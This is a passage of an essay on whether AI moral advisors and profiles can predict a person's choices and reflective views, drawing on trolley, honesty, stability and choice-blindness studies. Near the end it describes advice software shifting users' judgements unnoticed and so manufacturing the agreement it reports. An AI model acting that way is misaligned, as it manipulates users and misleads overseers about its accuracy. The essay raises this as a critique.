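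The natural benchmark for the software is the person who would otherwise decide, usually a relative, whom doctors call a surrogate. Researchers can measure a surrogate's accuracy by describing a medical situation to a patient who can still answer, asking what she would want, and separately asking the relative to guess. They can then compare the share of matches with the software's share for the same patients and situations. The software need not be perfect to be worth consulting, but it should do better than the relative, and both should do better than the majority answer. Park's and Peng's results cannot replace this comparison, because their studies did not include choices about medical treatment or guesses by relatives.

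One objection to the original predictor is that it relies on a patient's demographic group, although two women of the same age and religion may want opposite things at the end of their lives. The survey results give this objection some support, because simulations with only demographics hardly improved on the majority answer. The obvious response is to add personal data, which made simulations resemble the individual more in Park's study. But the improvement was smallest for social and moral attitudes, which may be the closest of the four groups to a choice about life support.

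Another objection is that a patient may want her daughter to decide for her, even if the daughter knows her wishes imperfectly. If so, a more accurate prediction doesn't justify replacing the daughter with software. The software could instead give the daughter an estimate to weigh against what she remembers, and the patient could say in advance whether she would like that.

Unlike Flora, who can read a draft of the letter and say that the system has misunderstood her, an unconscious patient cannot correct her profile. Afterwards, there may be no way to find out whether the prediction was right. Someone would have to test the prediction while she was well, and her answers then might differ from what she would want once she was ill.

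## Whether profiles predict what people do

Few studies of moral profiles test their predictions by observing what people do. The students in Exosoul's study reported their own digital behaviour in the same questionnaire as their traits. McVay and colleagues tested medics in virtual reality but give no effect sizes. Better evidence comes from experiments in which people answer questions first and later make a choice they believe has real consequences.

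### Five mice or one

The best-known experiment of this kind uses trolley dilemmas, named after an imaginary case in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it will kill one. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave 208 students ten such dilemmas in an online questionnaire. The students rated from 1 to 5 how appropriate it would be to sacrifice the one person, and how appropriate it would be not to. They also completed trait scales for empathy, psychopathy, enjoyment of hard thinking, concern for animals and how important it was to them to be a moral person.

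One or two weeks later, 192 of the students came to the laboratory, where each saw a shock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button that sent the shock to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

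In the laboratory 84 per cent pressed it, while only 66 per cent of the readers said they would. Readers who had found sacrifice more appropriate in the ten dilemmas were more likely to say yes. Each extra point on the five-point rating multiplied the odds of saying yes (the chance of yes divided by the chance of no) by about 2.14. Among the students who faced the cages, this odds ratio was 1.35, which the team could not distinguish from no effect. None of the trait scales predicted the choice either.

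Even if the odds ratio of 1.35 were exactly right, it would hardly help to predict what one person will do. A student with an average rating had about an 84 per cent chance of pressing the button. The chance would be 88 per cent for a student one point above average and 80 per cent for a student one point below. A system would predict that both press the button. It could make the same prediction for everybody without a profile and be right 84 per cent of the time.

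The dilemma ratings gave almost no information about what the students did, but some about how they felt. Students who had rated sacrifice as more appropriate reported less doubt about their decision and less discomfort. By the published statistics, the ratings account for about 10 per cent of the differences in discomfort that the other predictors left unexplained, and between 5 and 6 per cent of the unexplained differences in doubt.

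Students may not have fully believed in the shocks. On average, they estimated a 55 per cent chance that no shock would come, so many of them were weighing a risk of harm rather than a certainty. But they rated their discomfort at 5.3 out of 7 on average, and the results stayed the same when Bostyn and colleagues left out the students who were sure the shocks were fake.

### How strong is the null result?

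Plunkett and Greene (2019) reanalysed the data in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*. They argued that, because the students had to choose between two options, the natural predictor is a student's rating of how appropriate it is to sacrifice the one, minus the same student's rating of how appropriate it is not to. This difference had an odds ratio of 1.56 and a p-value of 0.077. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real relation, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) Plunkett and Greene concluded that the data give no strong evidence that the dilemmas predict the choice, and no evidence that they don't.

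Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, replied that a difference score loses information, because a student who finds both options appropriate gets the same score as one who finds neither appropriate. They added that their sample was large enough to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.15, so any relation they missed was probably small.

The disagreement matters less for a system that advises or forecasts for one person than it does for psychology. With an odds ratio of 1.56, a student one point above average on the difference score would press with a probability of 89 per cent and a student one point below with a probability of 77 per cent, so the system would forecast that both press.

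The study found a significant relation among the readers and none in the laboratory, but Evans and Brandt noted that this does not show that the two relations differ. When they tested the difference directly, it was not significant. Bostyn and Roets accepted the point but replied that the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference. The experiment therefore supports the claim that dilemma answers predict real choices poorly, but it doesn't establish that they predict imagined choices any better.

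### Shocks for people

Ghent University researchers, again led by Bostyn, later ran a version with human targets and real shocks. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants answered the usual hypothetical dilemmas and, two weeks later, each met three people who were working with the researchers. Two of the three would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that participants who wanted to redirect the shock had to walk up to that person, look them in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder.

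This time the hypothetical answers did predict the choices. The relation was moderate according to the paper's abstract, but "only very modest" according to Bostyn's essay. The two results may be compatible, because the human study had about four times as many participants as the mouse study and so could detect a weaker relation. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, describes the evidence from mice as mixed, citing a 2025 replication of the mouse study.

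Dickinson tested a version of the trolley problem with money in place of victims. His 301 online participants saw bags on two tracks, each bag worth a dollar to another participant, and decided in 15 cases whether to pull a lever to divert the trolley. One of these decisions then determined real payments. The same people had answered hypothetical life-and-death versions four or five years earlier, which makes this an unusually hard test of whether people's answers predict what they do.

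The old answers still had some predictive value. People who had always chosen the option with fewer deaths were 13 percentage points more likely than others to always choose the option that destroyed less money whenever the numbers differed. People who had at least once let more die when they could have prevented it were 18 points more likely to let more money go to waste. But only about 5 per cent of all participants let more money go to waste, so most people with this history still would not.

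Dickinson calls such a failure to act "immoral omission", but that label is questionable in some of his cases. When the side track also holds a bag, a participant may leave the lever alone because she thinks it wrong to take a stranger's money to save other people's. Her record would then match that of someone who didn't care.

### Traits and temptation

In both the mouse study and Dickinson's, traits predicted what people said about dilemmas better than what they did. Students who scored higher on psychopathy were more willing to sacrifice someone in hypothetical dilemmas (r = 0.24), as earlier research had found, but they were no more likely to press the button. In Dickinson's earlier study, scales for dark traits such as sadism and light ones such as faith in humanity had predicted hypothetical choices, but they mostly didn't predict choices with real money. The only clear result for immoral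 omissions was that people with darker personalities were *less* likely to make them, which went against his hypothesis.

The most consistent predictor of people's choices in Dickinson's study was their score on a test of six problems on which the first answer that comes to mind is often wrong. High scorers were more likely to choose the smaller loss when the money was real, but less likely to choose the smaller number of deaths in the hypothetical version. A designer who relied on the hypothetical results would therefore have wrongly expected high scorers to be less likely to choose the smaller loss of real money.

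Honesty-humility has a better record when the temptation is to cheat for one's own profit. In a typical experiment, a participant tosses a coin twice in private and wins money by reporting two heads. Nobody else sees the coin, but an honest group should report two heads 25 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent report it, researchers can estimate the share who would lie in order to win:

share of cheats = (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 20%

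Researchers still cannot tell which winners lied, since 25 of every 40 were telling the truth. In 2018, Daniel Heck and colleagues pooled many such experiments, using a method that accounts for honest winners, and found that people with low honesty-humility scores cheated more. In a 2020 meta-analysis of many studies, Isabel Thielmann and colleagues found that high scorers also tended to treat other players better in games about sharing money.

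As with the mice, knowing a person's score may not change the best guess about what they would do. If, to use invented figures, 15 per cent of high scorers and 40 per cent of low scorers would cheat in the coin game, the best guess about anyone in either group is that they would be honest, though that guess would be wrong for 40 per cent of low scorers.

The game also differs from Flora's problem. It offers a private gain at a stranger's expense, which is close to what the honesty-humility items about greed and flattery describe. If Flora exaggerates for Marek, she gains only his gratitude, and someone who would never take an extra pound for herself might readily lie for a friend. The evidence from Van den Berg and colleagues suggests that scales of moral values cannot predict this either. The scales correlated only weakly with volunteering and meat-eating, and the study relied on people's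 own reports of both.

### Worse or better than they expected

A system could ask Flora what she would do, but people often wrongly predict their own moral conduct, sometimes expecting to behave better than they do and sometimes worse.

In a 2000 study, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked students whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity sale. Many more said they would buy one than actually did. The students predicted their peers' behavior more realistically, which suggests that they knew how people generally behave but thought they were exceptions. FeldmanHall and colleagues found a similar error in 2012, when participants could keep money by letting another person receive electric shocks. According to *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, by Colman, Gold and Pulford, people said they would give up more money to spare the other person than they gave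 up when the shocks were real.

In a 2011 study by Rimma Teper and colleagues, one group took a mathematics test on a computer with a supposed fault that let them see the answers. Another group only imagined taking the test and predicted how much they would cheat. The group that took the test cheated less than the other group predicted.

Results from sacrificial dilemmas are also mixed. Colman and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making another child lose one.

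| Choice | Said they would | Did |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect a shock from five mice to one (Belgian students) | 66% | 84% |
| Redirect the loss of meals from five children to one (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
| The same (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |

Colman and colleagues suggest that the hot–cold empathy gap may be part of the explanation. The economist George Loewenstein uses this term for the way people in a calm state misjudge how a stronger feeling will affect them. A student at a desk may overestimate her generosity because she forgets how attractive it is to keep the money, and she may underestimate her honesty because she forgets how nervous cheating would make her. Teper's team found stronger bodily signs of arousal in people who faced the real temptation than in those who imagined it, which fits this account.

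The gap can explain almost any result. People who behave better than they predicted can be said to have underestimated their guilt, and those who behave worse, to have underestimated the temptation. To predict Flora's error, we would need to know beforehand whether guilt or temptation will be stronger when Marek rings.

A simpler possibility is that people overestimate how often they will take any kind of action. Buying a daffodil, revealing a hidden answer and clicking to redirect a meal are all actions, and fewer people took each one than the forecasts implied. If so, Flora is more likely than she thinks to leave Marek's message unanswered. But this explanation doesn't fit the mouse study, where more students acted than the readers' answers suggested.

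Most of these experiments compare one group's forecasts with another group's conduct, so they measure the average error but not how wrong each person was. If everyone's forecast were too generous by the same amount, the forecasts would still rank people correctly. With enough records of what users predicted and then did in one kind of situation, software could correct the average error. It would have to learn a separate correction for each kind of situation, because forecasts are too generous in some and too harsh in others.

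### When the record is the better guide

In a 1998 meta-analysis, Judith Ouellette and Wendy Wood compared how well past behaviour and intentions predict what people later do. Past behaviour was the better predictor for things people do often and in stable surroundings, such as wearing a seat belt, because people do them out of habit, with little deliberation. Intentions predicted better when people did something rarely or in changing circumstances. But in 2006 Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions, and found that behaviour changed considerably less than intentions did.

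Moral dilemmas that send someone to an advisor are usually of the rare kind. Flora has written two references for friends and exaggerated both times. A standard way to turn such a record into a forecast, if all rates of exaggeration seemed equally likely at the start, is

chance of doing it again = (times done + 1) / (opportunities + 2)

This gives 3/4 for Flora. If she had exaggerated 18 times in 20, the estimate would be 19/22, or 86 per cent, and much less uncertain. The formula assumes that the next occasion resembles the earlier ones. If Marek were applying to a hospital rather than a shop, the system might learn very little from the two old letters.

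*Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* shows that a record of someone's decision can quickly stop being useful for predicting what they will do. After the first decision, participants watched the shocks and then faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain fairly. According to Bostyn, knowing someone's first decision did not help the researchers predict the second.

The popularity of one option could explain why two-thirds of people repeated their choice even though the first choice did not help predict the second. If 79 per cent of people choose that option each time, and the two decisions are unrelated, then 0.79² + 0.21², or 67 per cent, will make the same choice twice by chance.

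### One act or the average of many

Psychologists have argued about such results since 1968, when Walter Mischel published *Personality and Assessment*. He observed that correlations between trait scores and behavior in a particular situation rarely exceeded about 0.30, and that people who behave honestly in one setting are often dishonest in another. Some psychologists concluded that situations determine conduct more than character does.

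Situations are not obviously better predictors, though. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer expressed several famous situational effects as correlations and found that they were not much larger than the correlations Mischel had criticised. Standing in front of the mouse cages instead of imagining them raised the share of students who would press from 66 to 84 per cent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2. It is also hard to guess which features of a situation will matter. In the experiments with human targets, neither the targets' gender nor their distance from the participant had a significant effect, but the history of who had already suffered changed many decisions.

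In 2001, William Fleeson proposed treating a trait as a distribution of behaviour. He had people report several times a day how they were behaving, and found that each person's behaviour varied so widely that a typical introvert was often outgoing. But people's averages over many occasions were stable, as in Epstein's studies. These were self-reports, although people made them soon after the event. On this account, Mischel was right that single acts are hard to predict from traits, though people's average behaviour is consistent, as his opponents argued.

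Suppose Flora is more honest than her brother by one point on a seven-point scale, and each of them typically varies by 1.5 points from one occasion to the next. If the variations follow a normal distribution, Flora will act more honestly than her brother on 68 per cent of single occasions. If their behaviour is averaged over 20 occasions each, her average will be higher 98 per cent of the time. Software could therefore identify the more honest sibling with near certainty and still often be wrong about which of them will exaggerate on a given day.

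Mischel later looked for consistency in how each person's behavior varies across situations. With Yuichi Shoda and others, he observed children at a summer camp and found that some were reliably aggressive when adults warned them but not when other children teased them, while others showed the reverse pattern. Averaging each child's behavior across situations would hide this difference. Flora might similarly tell the truth to customers but exaggerate for friends. A profile that included such patterns could improve predictions of single acts, but it would require several observations of her in each type of situation, and few people write that many references.

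### Whether a wrong forecast counts against the profile

Suppose a profile records that Flora values honesty, but she writes the misleading letter. The profile has failed as a prediction of her conduct, but it may still be right about her considered preference, because she may have acted against her values.

Some psychologists would add that moral dilemmas were never meant to predict behaviour. Plunkett and Greene argue that trolley cases are useful because nearly everyone gives different answers to the two cases in certain pairs, which helps to separate the mental processes that people share. They say that criticising such cases for not predicting individual conduct is like criticising an optical illusion for not measuring eyesight. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue that people's reactions to hypothetical cases are worth studying even if they don't match behaviour, because most people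 never face such choices themselves but do judge others who face them. These arguments defend the research, but they are less help to a designer who wants to use dilemma answers to describe one person.

Not every failed prediction can be excused as weakness of will. The participants who switched in the shock experiment did not seem weak, and one told the researchers about deliberately doing the opposite of the first time. Someone who believed throughout that no one person should bear all the pain would redirect the shock once and then leave it alone. A profile based on the usual dilemmas would record only how willing this person was to harm one to spare two, so the second decision would look inconsistent. The wrong prediction would count against the profile because it left out a value the person acted on. Kahane (2015) raises a related doubt in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, arguing that ordinary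 moral notions explain the answers researchers call utilitarian better than a utilitarian outlook does.

Real situations can change people's judgements as well as their actions. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) had people judge decisions that could cost quiz participants their winnings. Judgements of the real decisions differed from judgements of the hypothetical ones. Perhaps people judging the real decisions noticed something relevant, or perhaps they were distracted. If they noticed something relevant, the questionnaire answer was less informed, and a profile built from it would need correcting.

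Asking a person afterwards whether she stands by what she did is one way to tell a lapse from a mistake in the profile. If Flora regrets the letter, the profile doesn't need to change. If she says that loyalty mattered more in this case and still thinks so a month later, the system should revise the profile. Her answer is imperfect evidence, because people also find reasons to approve of what they have already done.

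What people do is better evidence of their values when acting on those values would be easy. Flora may have lied for Marek because she feared an argument with him. That fear can't explain why she would overstate the experience of a former colleague she hardly knows, who asked only for a reference confirming her dates of employment. If Flora did that repeatedly, with no one to please and nothing to gain, it would be hard to keep believing that she values honesty in references, whatever she had ticked on the questionnaire.

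## Whether profiles capture what people think on reflection

Few studies have given people the facts of a moral case and time to consider them before asking what they think. Participants in the kidney studies often chose in about six seconds. The medics' profiles came from decisions they made on first seeing the triage cases, and the people on whom the digital twins were modeled were working through hundreds of survey questions. Researchers mostly judged these profiles by how well they predicted other answers people gave just as quickly.

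A profile can predict a person's quick answers well but their considered preferences less well. Suppose a model correctly predicts 90 per cent of Flora's quick yes-or-no answers, and reflection would change 15 per cent of those answers. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to which answers change, its prediction matches her considered answer when it was right and she keeps her answer, or when it was wrong and she changes it. This happens 78 per cent of the time (0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15). Flora's own quick answers would match her considered ones 85 per cent of the time, so they would be a better guide than the model.

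The 15 per cent is invented. What researchers have measured is how often people change their answers when someone simply asks them again.

### The same question on another day

*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (2017), by Erik Helzer and colleagues, reports a study in which 122 adults said whether it was appropriate to sacrifice something valuable in each of five dilemmas, in two sessions at least eight days apart. Their average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66. At that correlation, about 73 per cent of people would be in the same half of the group both times. In two further experiments, people made 32 judgements across eight contexts known to affect such answers. Those who were more willing than others to approve a sacrifice in one context tended to be more willing in the rest, and totals over many judgements were almost perfectly consistent.

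Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, found the same correlation but drew a less comfortable conclusion. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which killing one person would save others, then repeated them about a week later with the characters' names changed. The correlation for single dilemmas averaged 0.66. But for each dilemma, an average of 14 per cent of people switched between saying that the character should act and saying that he or she should not. Another 11 per cent moved onto or off the neutral midpoint. Reversals were least common for a surgeon who could kill a patient for his organs (8 per cent) and most common for a visitor to a chemical plant who could divert poisonous gas towards a single worker (20 per cent). The reversals averaged 3.6 points on a seven-point scale, which is more than a small shift across the midpoint.

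Both conclusions can be right, because totals over many judgements are more stable than single answers, just as average behaviour is more stable than single acts.

Answers to questionnaires made of general statements are not clearly more stable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected retest correlations for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which ranged from 0.68 for fairness to 0.82 for purity in one study and from 0.46 to 0.75 in another. All are lower than the 0.89 that Henry and colleagues found for honesty-humility, so people's descriptions of their own habits may be more stable than their statements of principle.

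The kidney studies repeated some pairs of patients in every session. For each pair, Boerstler and colleagues measured how often participants chose the patient they picked most often overall. In the second study, they did so more than 99 per cent of the time on each of three easy pairs, but 86 to 88 per cent of the time on each of three hard ones. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time. Participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 on one of the hard pairs, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause of the changes.

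*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by much of the same team, described patients by eight features and analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people departed from their usual choice in 6 to 20 per cent of their answers to a repeated pair of patients, depending on the pair.

### The best score a perfect model could get

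If Flora doesn't always agree with herself, no model can always agree with her. One can calculate the limit by assuming that she has one settled view on each question, and that each answer independently has the same chance, p, of expressing it. Two answers agree if both express the settled view or both miss it:

chance of repeating an answer = p² + (1 − p)²

If she repeats 85 per cent of her yes-or-no answers, solving for p gives

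p = (1 + √(2 × 0.85 − 1)) / 2 = 0.92

A model that always predicted her settled view would therefore match a single answer only 92 per cent of the time. The table gives the limit for other rates.

| How often she repeats an answer | Best possible match with a single answer |
|---|---|
| 95% | 97% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 85% | 92% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 75% | 85% |

The limit is higher than the repeat rate because an error in either answer can make the two disagree, while the model's prediction does not vary. This is also why a normalised accuracy can exceed 1.

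These limits assume that Flora wavers equally on every question, and the kidney data suggest that people don't. Suppose instead that she always gives the same answer to 70 per cent of the questions and answers the other 30 per cent as if by tossing a coin. She would still repeat 85 per cent of her answers (all of the 70, and half of the 30), but the best possible match would also be 85 per cent. If she has settled views and random lapses, the true limit is between 85 and 92 per cent.

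In the kidney studies, Boerstler and colleagues compared each answer with the person's usual one, so their 86 per cent is already an estimate of p. Someone with that score would give the same answer on two occasions only about 76 per cent of the time. The estimate is also slightly too high, because it treats whichever answer was more common as the person's usual one. Someone who chose 20 answers by tossing a coin would score about 59 per cent on average, rather than 50.

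Across all six repeated pairs in that study, people gave the same answer an average of 93 per cent of the time. The weighted-sum models that Cousins and colleagues fitted to the same data predicted 89 per cent of held-back answers. The repeated pairs may not be typical of the rest, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the remaining error comes from people changing their answers, which a better model couldn't remove.

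A designer who wants to measure a person's settled view can ask the same question more than once. If each answer has a 92 per cent chance of expressing that view, the majority of three answers has a 98 per cent chance of doing so.

The 92 per cent limit doesn't apply if Flora really changes her mind. Suppose she changes her view on 15 per cent of the questions between March and April and never wavers otherwise. She again repeats 85 per cent of her answers. But a model of her April views could match all of her April answers, while a perfect model of her March views would match only 85 per cent of them. The repeat rate is the same whether she wavered or changed her mind, so it can't show which figure applies.

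Moods cause a similar problem. If Flora is angry with a friend one evening and answers every question about loyalty more harshly, her lapses are no longer independent. A model that inferred her anger from her first few answers could predict the rest of that evening's answers better than a model of her settled views, and so score higher even though its advice to her would be worse.

### A change of mind or a lapse

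Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tried to find out whether people had changed their answers for reasons. They asked the participants back for a third week, and 241 gave usable answers. When someone revises a view after thinking, the new view should normally last, but people who had changed an answer between the first two weeks were more likely to change it again by the third. For reversals, the odds were about five times as high.

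When asked directly, nearly half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas or discussed them between sessions, and 16 per cent said they had changed their mind about at least one as a result. Those who said they had changed their mind accounted for only about 19 per cent of the reversals in the first week, little more than their share of the group. Scores for open-minded and reflective thinking hardly predicted who changed.

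The study found little sign that the changes were reasoned, though the evidence is indirect. People don't always know why they changed an answer, and one of the thinking scales was unreliable. Someone who changed an answer twice could also still be working the problem out. The changes came from many people rather than a few erratic ones, since 54 per cent reversed at least one answer and only about 5 per cent reversed more than two.

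Some of the kidney participants were much less consistent than others. Keswani and colleagues divided people by how steadily they answered the repeated pairs and by how much the weights fitted to their answers shifted between sessions. The 153 people who were unsteady in both respects were much harder to predict than the 147 who were steady in both, with an error rate 16 percentage points higher for one kind of model. Predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse as they answered more questions after the model was trained, so a profile of such a user would go out of date within days.

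Even the steadier participants came to rely on somewhat fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. People may have grown tired and taken a short cut, in which case an advisor should follow their earlier answers. Or they may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case it should follow the later ones. Both explanations predict the same choices, so the researchers conclude that software also needs to collect people's reasons.

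### What moves an answer

The order of the questions can change the answers. In two studies, from 2012 and 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that moral judgements about trolley cases depended on which case people read first, even among professional philosophers. In the second study, making some participants wait and encouraging them to consider other versions of the case before answering did not shrink the effect. If Flora's profile says that she condemns exaggerated references, her answer may have depended on whether the questionnaire had just asked her about a fraudulent surgeon or a kind lie to a dying relative.

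People may also fail to recognise their own answers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles adapted from the Ethics Position Questionnaire, and the rest rated statements about current issues, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime.

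The researchers had covered some of the statements on the first page with a thin slip of paper bearing the opposite statements. When the participant turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email then turned back to find a high rating beside the statement that monitoring should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants to read several statements aloud, two of them reversed, and explain their ratings.

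Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even counting cases where they said only afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversed answer, and many argued coherently for the view they had just rejected. People noticed more often when their ratings were extreme, but they still missed almost a third of the reversals of a 1 or a 9. People who said they had strong moral opinions noticed reversals no more often than the rest.

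This effect, called choice blindness, is a problem for any system that asks users to check their profiles. If Flora were shown a profile that ranked loyalty above candour, she might agree with it and explain why, even if her answers had shown the opposite.

Flora may still have a view. In *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019) compare two interpretations, that a person is mistaken about what she chose or that her choice changed without her noticing. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports behavioural and pupil-size evidence that people can detect a swap without saying so. Some participants in the park may also have found it easier to agree with the researcher, who had just summed up "their" opinion aloud. On any of these accounts, Flora's agreement with a summary is weak evidence that it is right, because she might agree with a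 wrong one too.

In laboratory studies, more thinking time has had little average effect on moral judgments. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (2024) combines 68 studies with about 14,000 participants. In some studies, participants judged sacrificial dilemmas under time pressure or while remembering patterns of dots. In others, they were told to think carefully or wait. According to an influential theory, reflection makes people more willing to sacrifice one person for the greater number. The average effect in that direction was 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and it disappeared after a correction for unpublished studies.

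That is evidence against a general shift towards one kind of answer. It doesn't show that reflection leaves individuals' answers unchanged, since changes in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. Having a few extra seconds, or not having to remember a pattern of dots, is also far from having adequate information and time.

Arguments can have a larger effect. In a 2012 experiment by Joseph Paxton and colleagues, a strong argument for a view that most people find repellent persuaded participants more than a weak one did, but only if they had time to consider it. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported in 2020 that students who had discussed the ethics of eating meat in class were more likely than other students to say that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and bought less meat on campus afterwards. Flora's conversation at lunch might have had a similar effect.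 A questionnaire from the day before would not have predicted this unless it had included questions about how she responds to such arguments.

### Correcting for ignorance, confusion and bias

If people's answers contain errors, software might remove them and predict what the person would have said otherwise. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg proposed this in 2021, using kidney allocation as their example. The software would first learn a model of each person's judgements and then correct it for ignorance, confusion and bias. The proposal is a practical relative of the ideal-adviser theories. (Sinnott-Armstrong has since founded a company called Patient Preference Predictors.)

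Ignorance, confusion and bias need different remedies. The remedy for ignorance is to give people the facts before they choose, or to enter the correct facts into the model afterwards. People get confused when they have to weigh too many features at once, and a model can help because it applies the same weights, estimated from many answers, to every patient. The remedy for bias is to remove the features that ought not to count.

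In a weighted sum, removing a feature means setting its weight to zero. In the earlier example of Flora's choice between two kidney patients, patient A led by 0.2 points, and the model gave a probability of 0.55 that she would pick A. Suppose A is also two obesity categories above the other patient, and Flora's answers imply a weight of −0.3 per category. A now trails by 0.4 points, and the probability falls to 0.40. If Flora says that obesity shouldn't matter, the software removes that feature and the recommendation switches back to A.

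The deletion works well here because the kidney researchers mostly assigned features at random. In records of real decisions, features are correlated. If heavier patients also tended to work fewer hours, and the designer left obesity out before fitting the model, part of Flora's aversion to obesity would appear as a larger weight for working hours, and the model would still be biased against heavier patients.

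It is harder to decide what counts as a bias. Most people would agree that being swayed by a patient's race is one. But Flora gives friends more leeway than strangers, and designers could disagree about whether that is partiality or loyalty. If the designer decides, the corrected profile describes the designer's morality as well as Flora's. Flora can decide for herself only if she knows which features sway her and why, and people often don't. Software that relied on the kidney interviewee's initial dismissal of working hours would have deleted a consideration that the person had a reason to use.

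A cautious system would therefore propose a correction and explain what it changes: "You chose the lighter patient in most of these close cases. Should weight count?" Flora might say no, or she might say that she was thinking about how well the patient would recover, in which case the system should look for a better measure of that. Her acceptance would be better evidence of her views if the system sometimes offered a correction that her answers did not support, to see whether she accepted that too.

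### Values that conflict, have exceptions and change

In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object that people do not have the stable set of values that Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor presupposes. They think this would be a problem even if users' answers contained no errors. A user who tells the advisor to avoid racial discrimination might also want to favour shops owned by members of minorities. One who forbids all violence would presumably still want someone to tackle an armed attacker. Giubilini and Savulescu expected such clashes to be rare, but Liu and colleagues say that people's values conflict every day and that every principle has exceptions.

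Values also change, sometimes gradually and sometimes after a single event, such as watching the video of George Floyd's murder. A user could edit her criteria, but she might not notice that her values had changed until she had acted on outdated advice. Liu and colleagues also argue that there is no moment when a person is free of bias and can enter her "true" values. People construct their preferences to suit the situation and the options before them. This flexibility helps them deal with new circumstances, so an advisor that treated it as a fault would be correcting something people need.

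The objection is strongest against a short list of declared principles. A system that learns from choices can estimate the rate at which Flora trades honesty against loyalty without asking her to rank them, and a model with interaction terms can let that rate differ between friends and customers. Liu and colleagues thought that software able to learn a person's priorities in every kind of situation would amount to artificial general intelligence. Language models have since made it possible to describe a new situation in ordinary words, but Park and colleagues' results show that the models' predictions of an individual's moral attitudes still fall well short of the person's own consistency.

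The claim about bias also proves less than it seems to, because a considered preference, as the term is used here, doesn't require a moment without any bias. If Flora gives the same answer when she is tired on Monday, annoyed with Marek on Thursday and cheerful the following week, those moods are unlikely to explain it, though repeating the question won't remove a bias she has every day.

The usual reply about change is that a profile can be revised through use, so when Flora rejects a recommendation, the system adjusts. But the right adjustment depends on why she rejected it. Suppose she has favoured the honest letter in five similar cases and favours the misleading one in the sixth. If she has changed her mind, the system should give more weight to recent choices, but if she was tired, it should limit the effect of stray answers. Keswani and colleagues mention methods for doing each. As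 with a lapse in conduct, the system would have to ask her which explanation is right.

### When the advice changes the user

Revision through use has another weakness. Flora hears the system's advice before she corrects the system, so the advice may already have influenced her correction. Wolff's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, reports four experiments on how such advice affects moral choices. In the first, with nine sacrificial dilemmas, advice to respect a moral rule made people more likely to choose that option, while advice to maximise the good had little effect. In the second, with twenty everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and selfish advice moved people's choices. The third gave participants advice from both an AI and a human. When the two agreed, people mostly followed them. When they disagreed, people relied on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed,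 regardless of which adviser had given it. Across the experiments, the AI was about as persuasive as the human.

In the fourth experiment, which matters most for a profile, participants made a decision, received advice and then decided again. They kept their first decision much less often when the advice opposed it, particularly in everyday dilemmas. Such changes aren't necessarily bad, because people may learn from good advice something they had missed. However, Wolff concludes that people largely use advice to save effort. If that is right, many of the revised answers are no more considered than the originals.

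People may underestimate how much advice changes their moral judgements. In a 2023 study by Sebastian Krügel and colleagues, advice from ChatGPT shifted participants' judgements about trolley cases, though the chatbot argued for opposite sides on different occasions. Participants underestimated how much it had affected them. False feedback about a person's own views can also shift those views. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier findings that people come to like an option more after someone falsely presents it as their own choice. McKay, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *I once was blind*, used the same kind of false feedback to change religious attitudes in three studies.

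A system could therefore help to create the preference it later confirms. Suppose its profiles are worthless, so it recommends one of two options at random. Half of its users already prefer the recommended option. If 30 per cent of the others change their minds after hearing the advice, agreement rises to 65 per cent. The company could then report that the system matches its users' values nearly two-thirds of the time. If the system learns from the new answers, its next predictions will be more accurate because the users have become more like their profiles.

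To avoid this, the system would have to record Flora's view before giving its own, and separate the answers she gave before advice from those she gave after. It could also give no advice on some questions, and use her answers to those to check whether her values were changing or only what she told the machine.

### A sound test

None of the kidney, triage or survey studies compared a profile with what the same people thought after informed and repeated reflection. A study that did so could run as follows:

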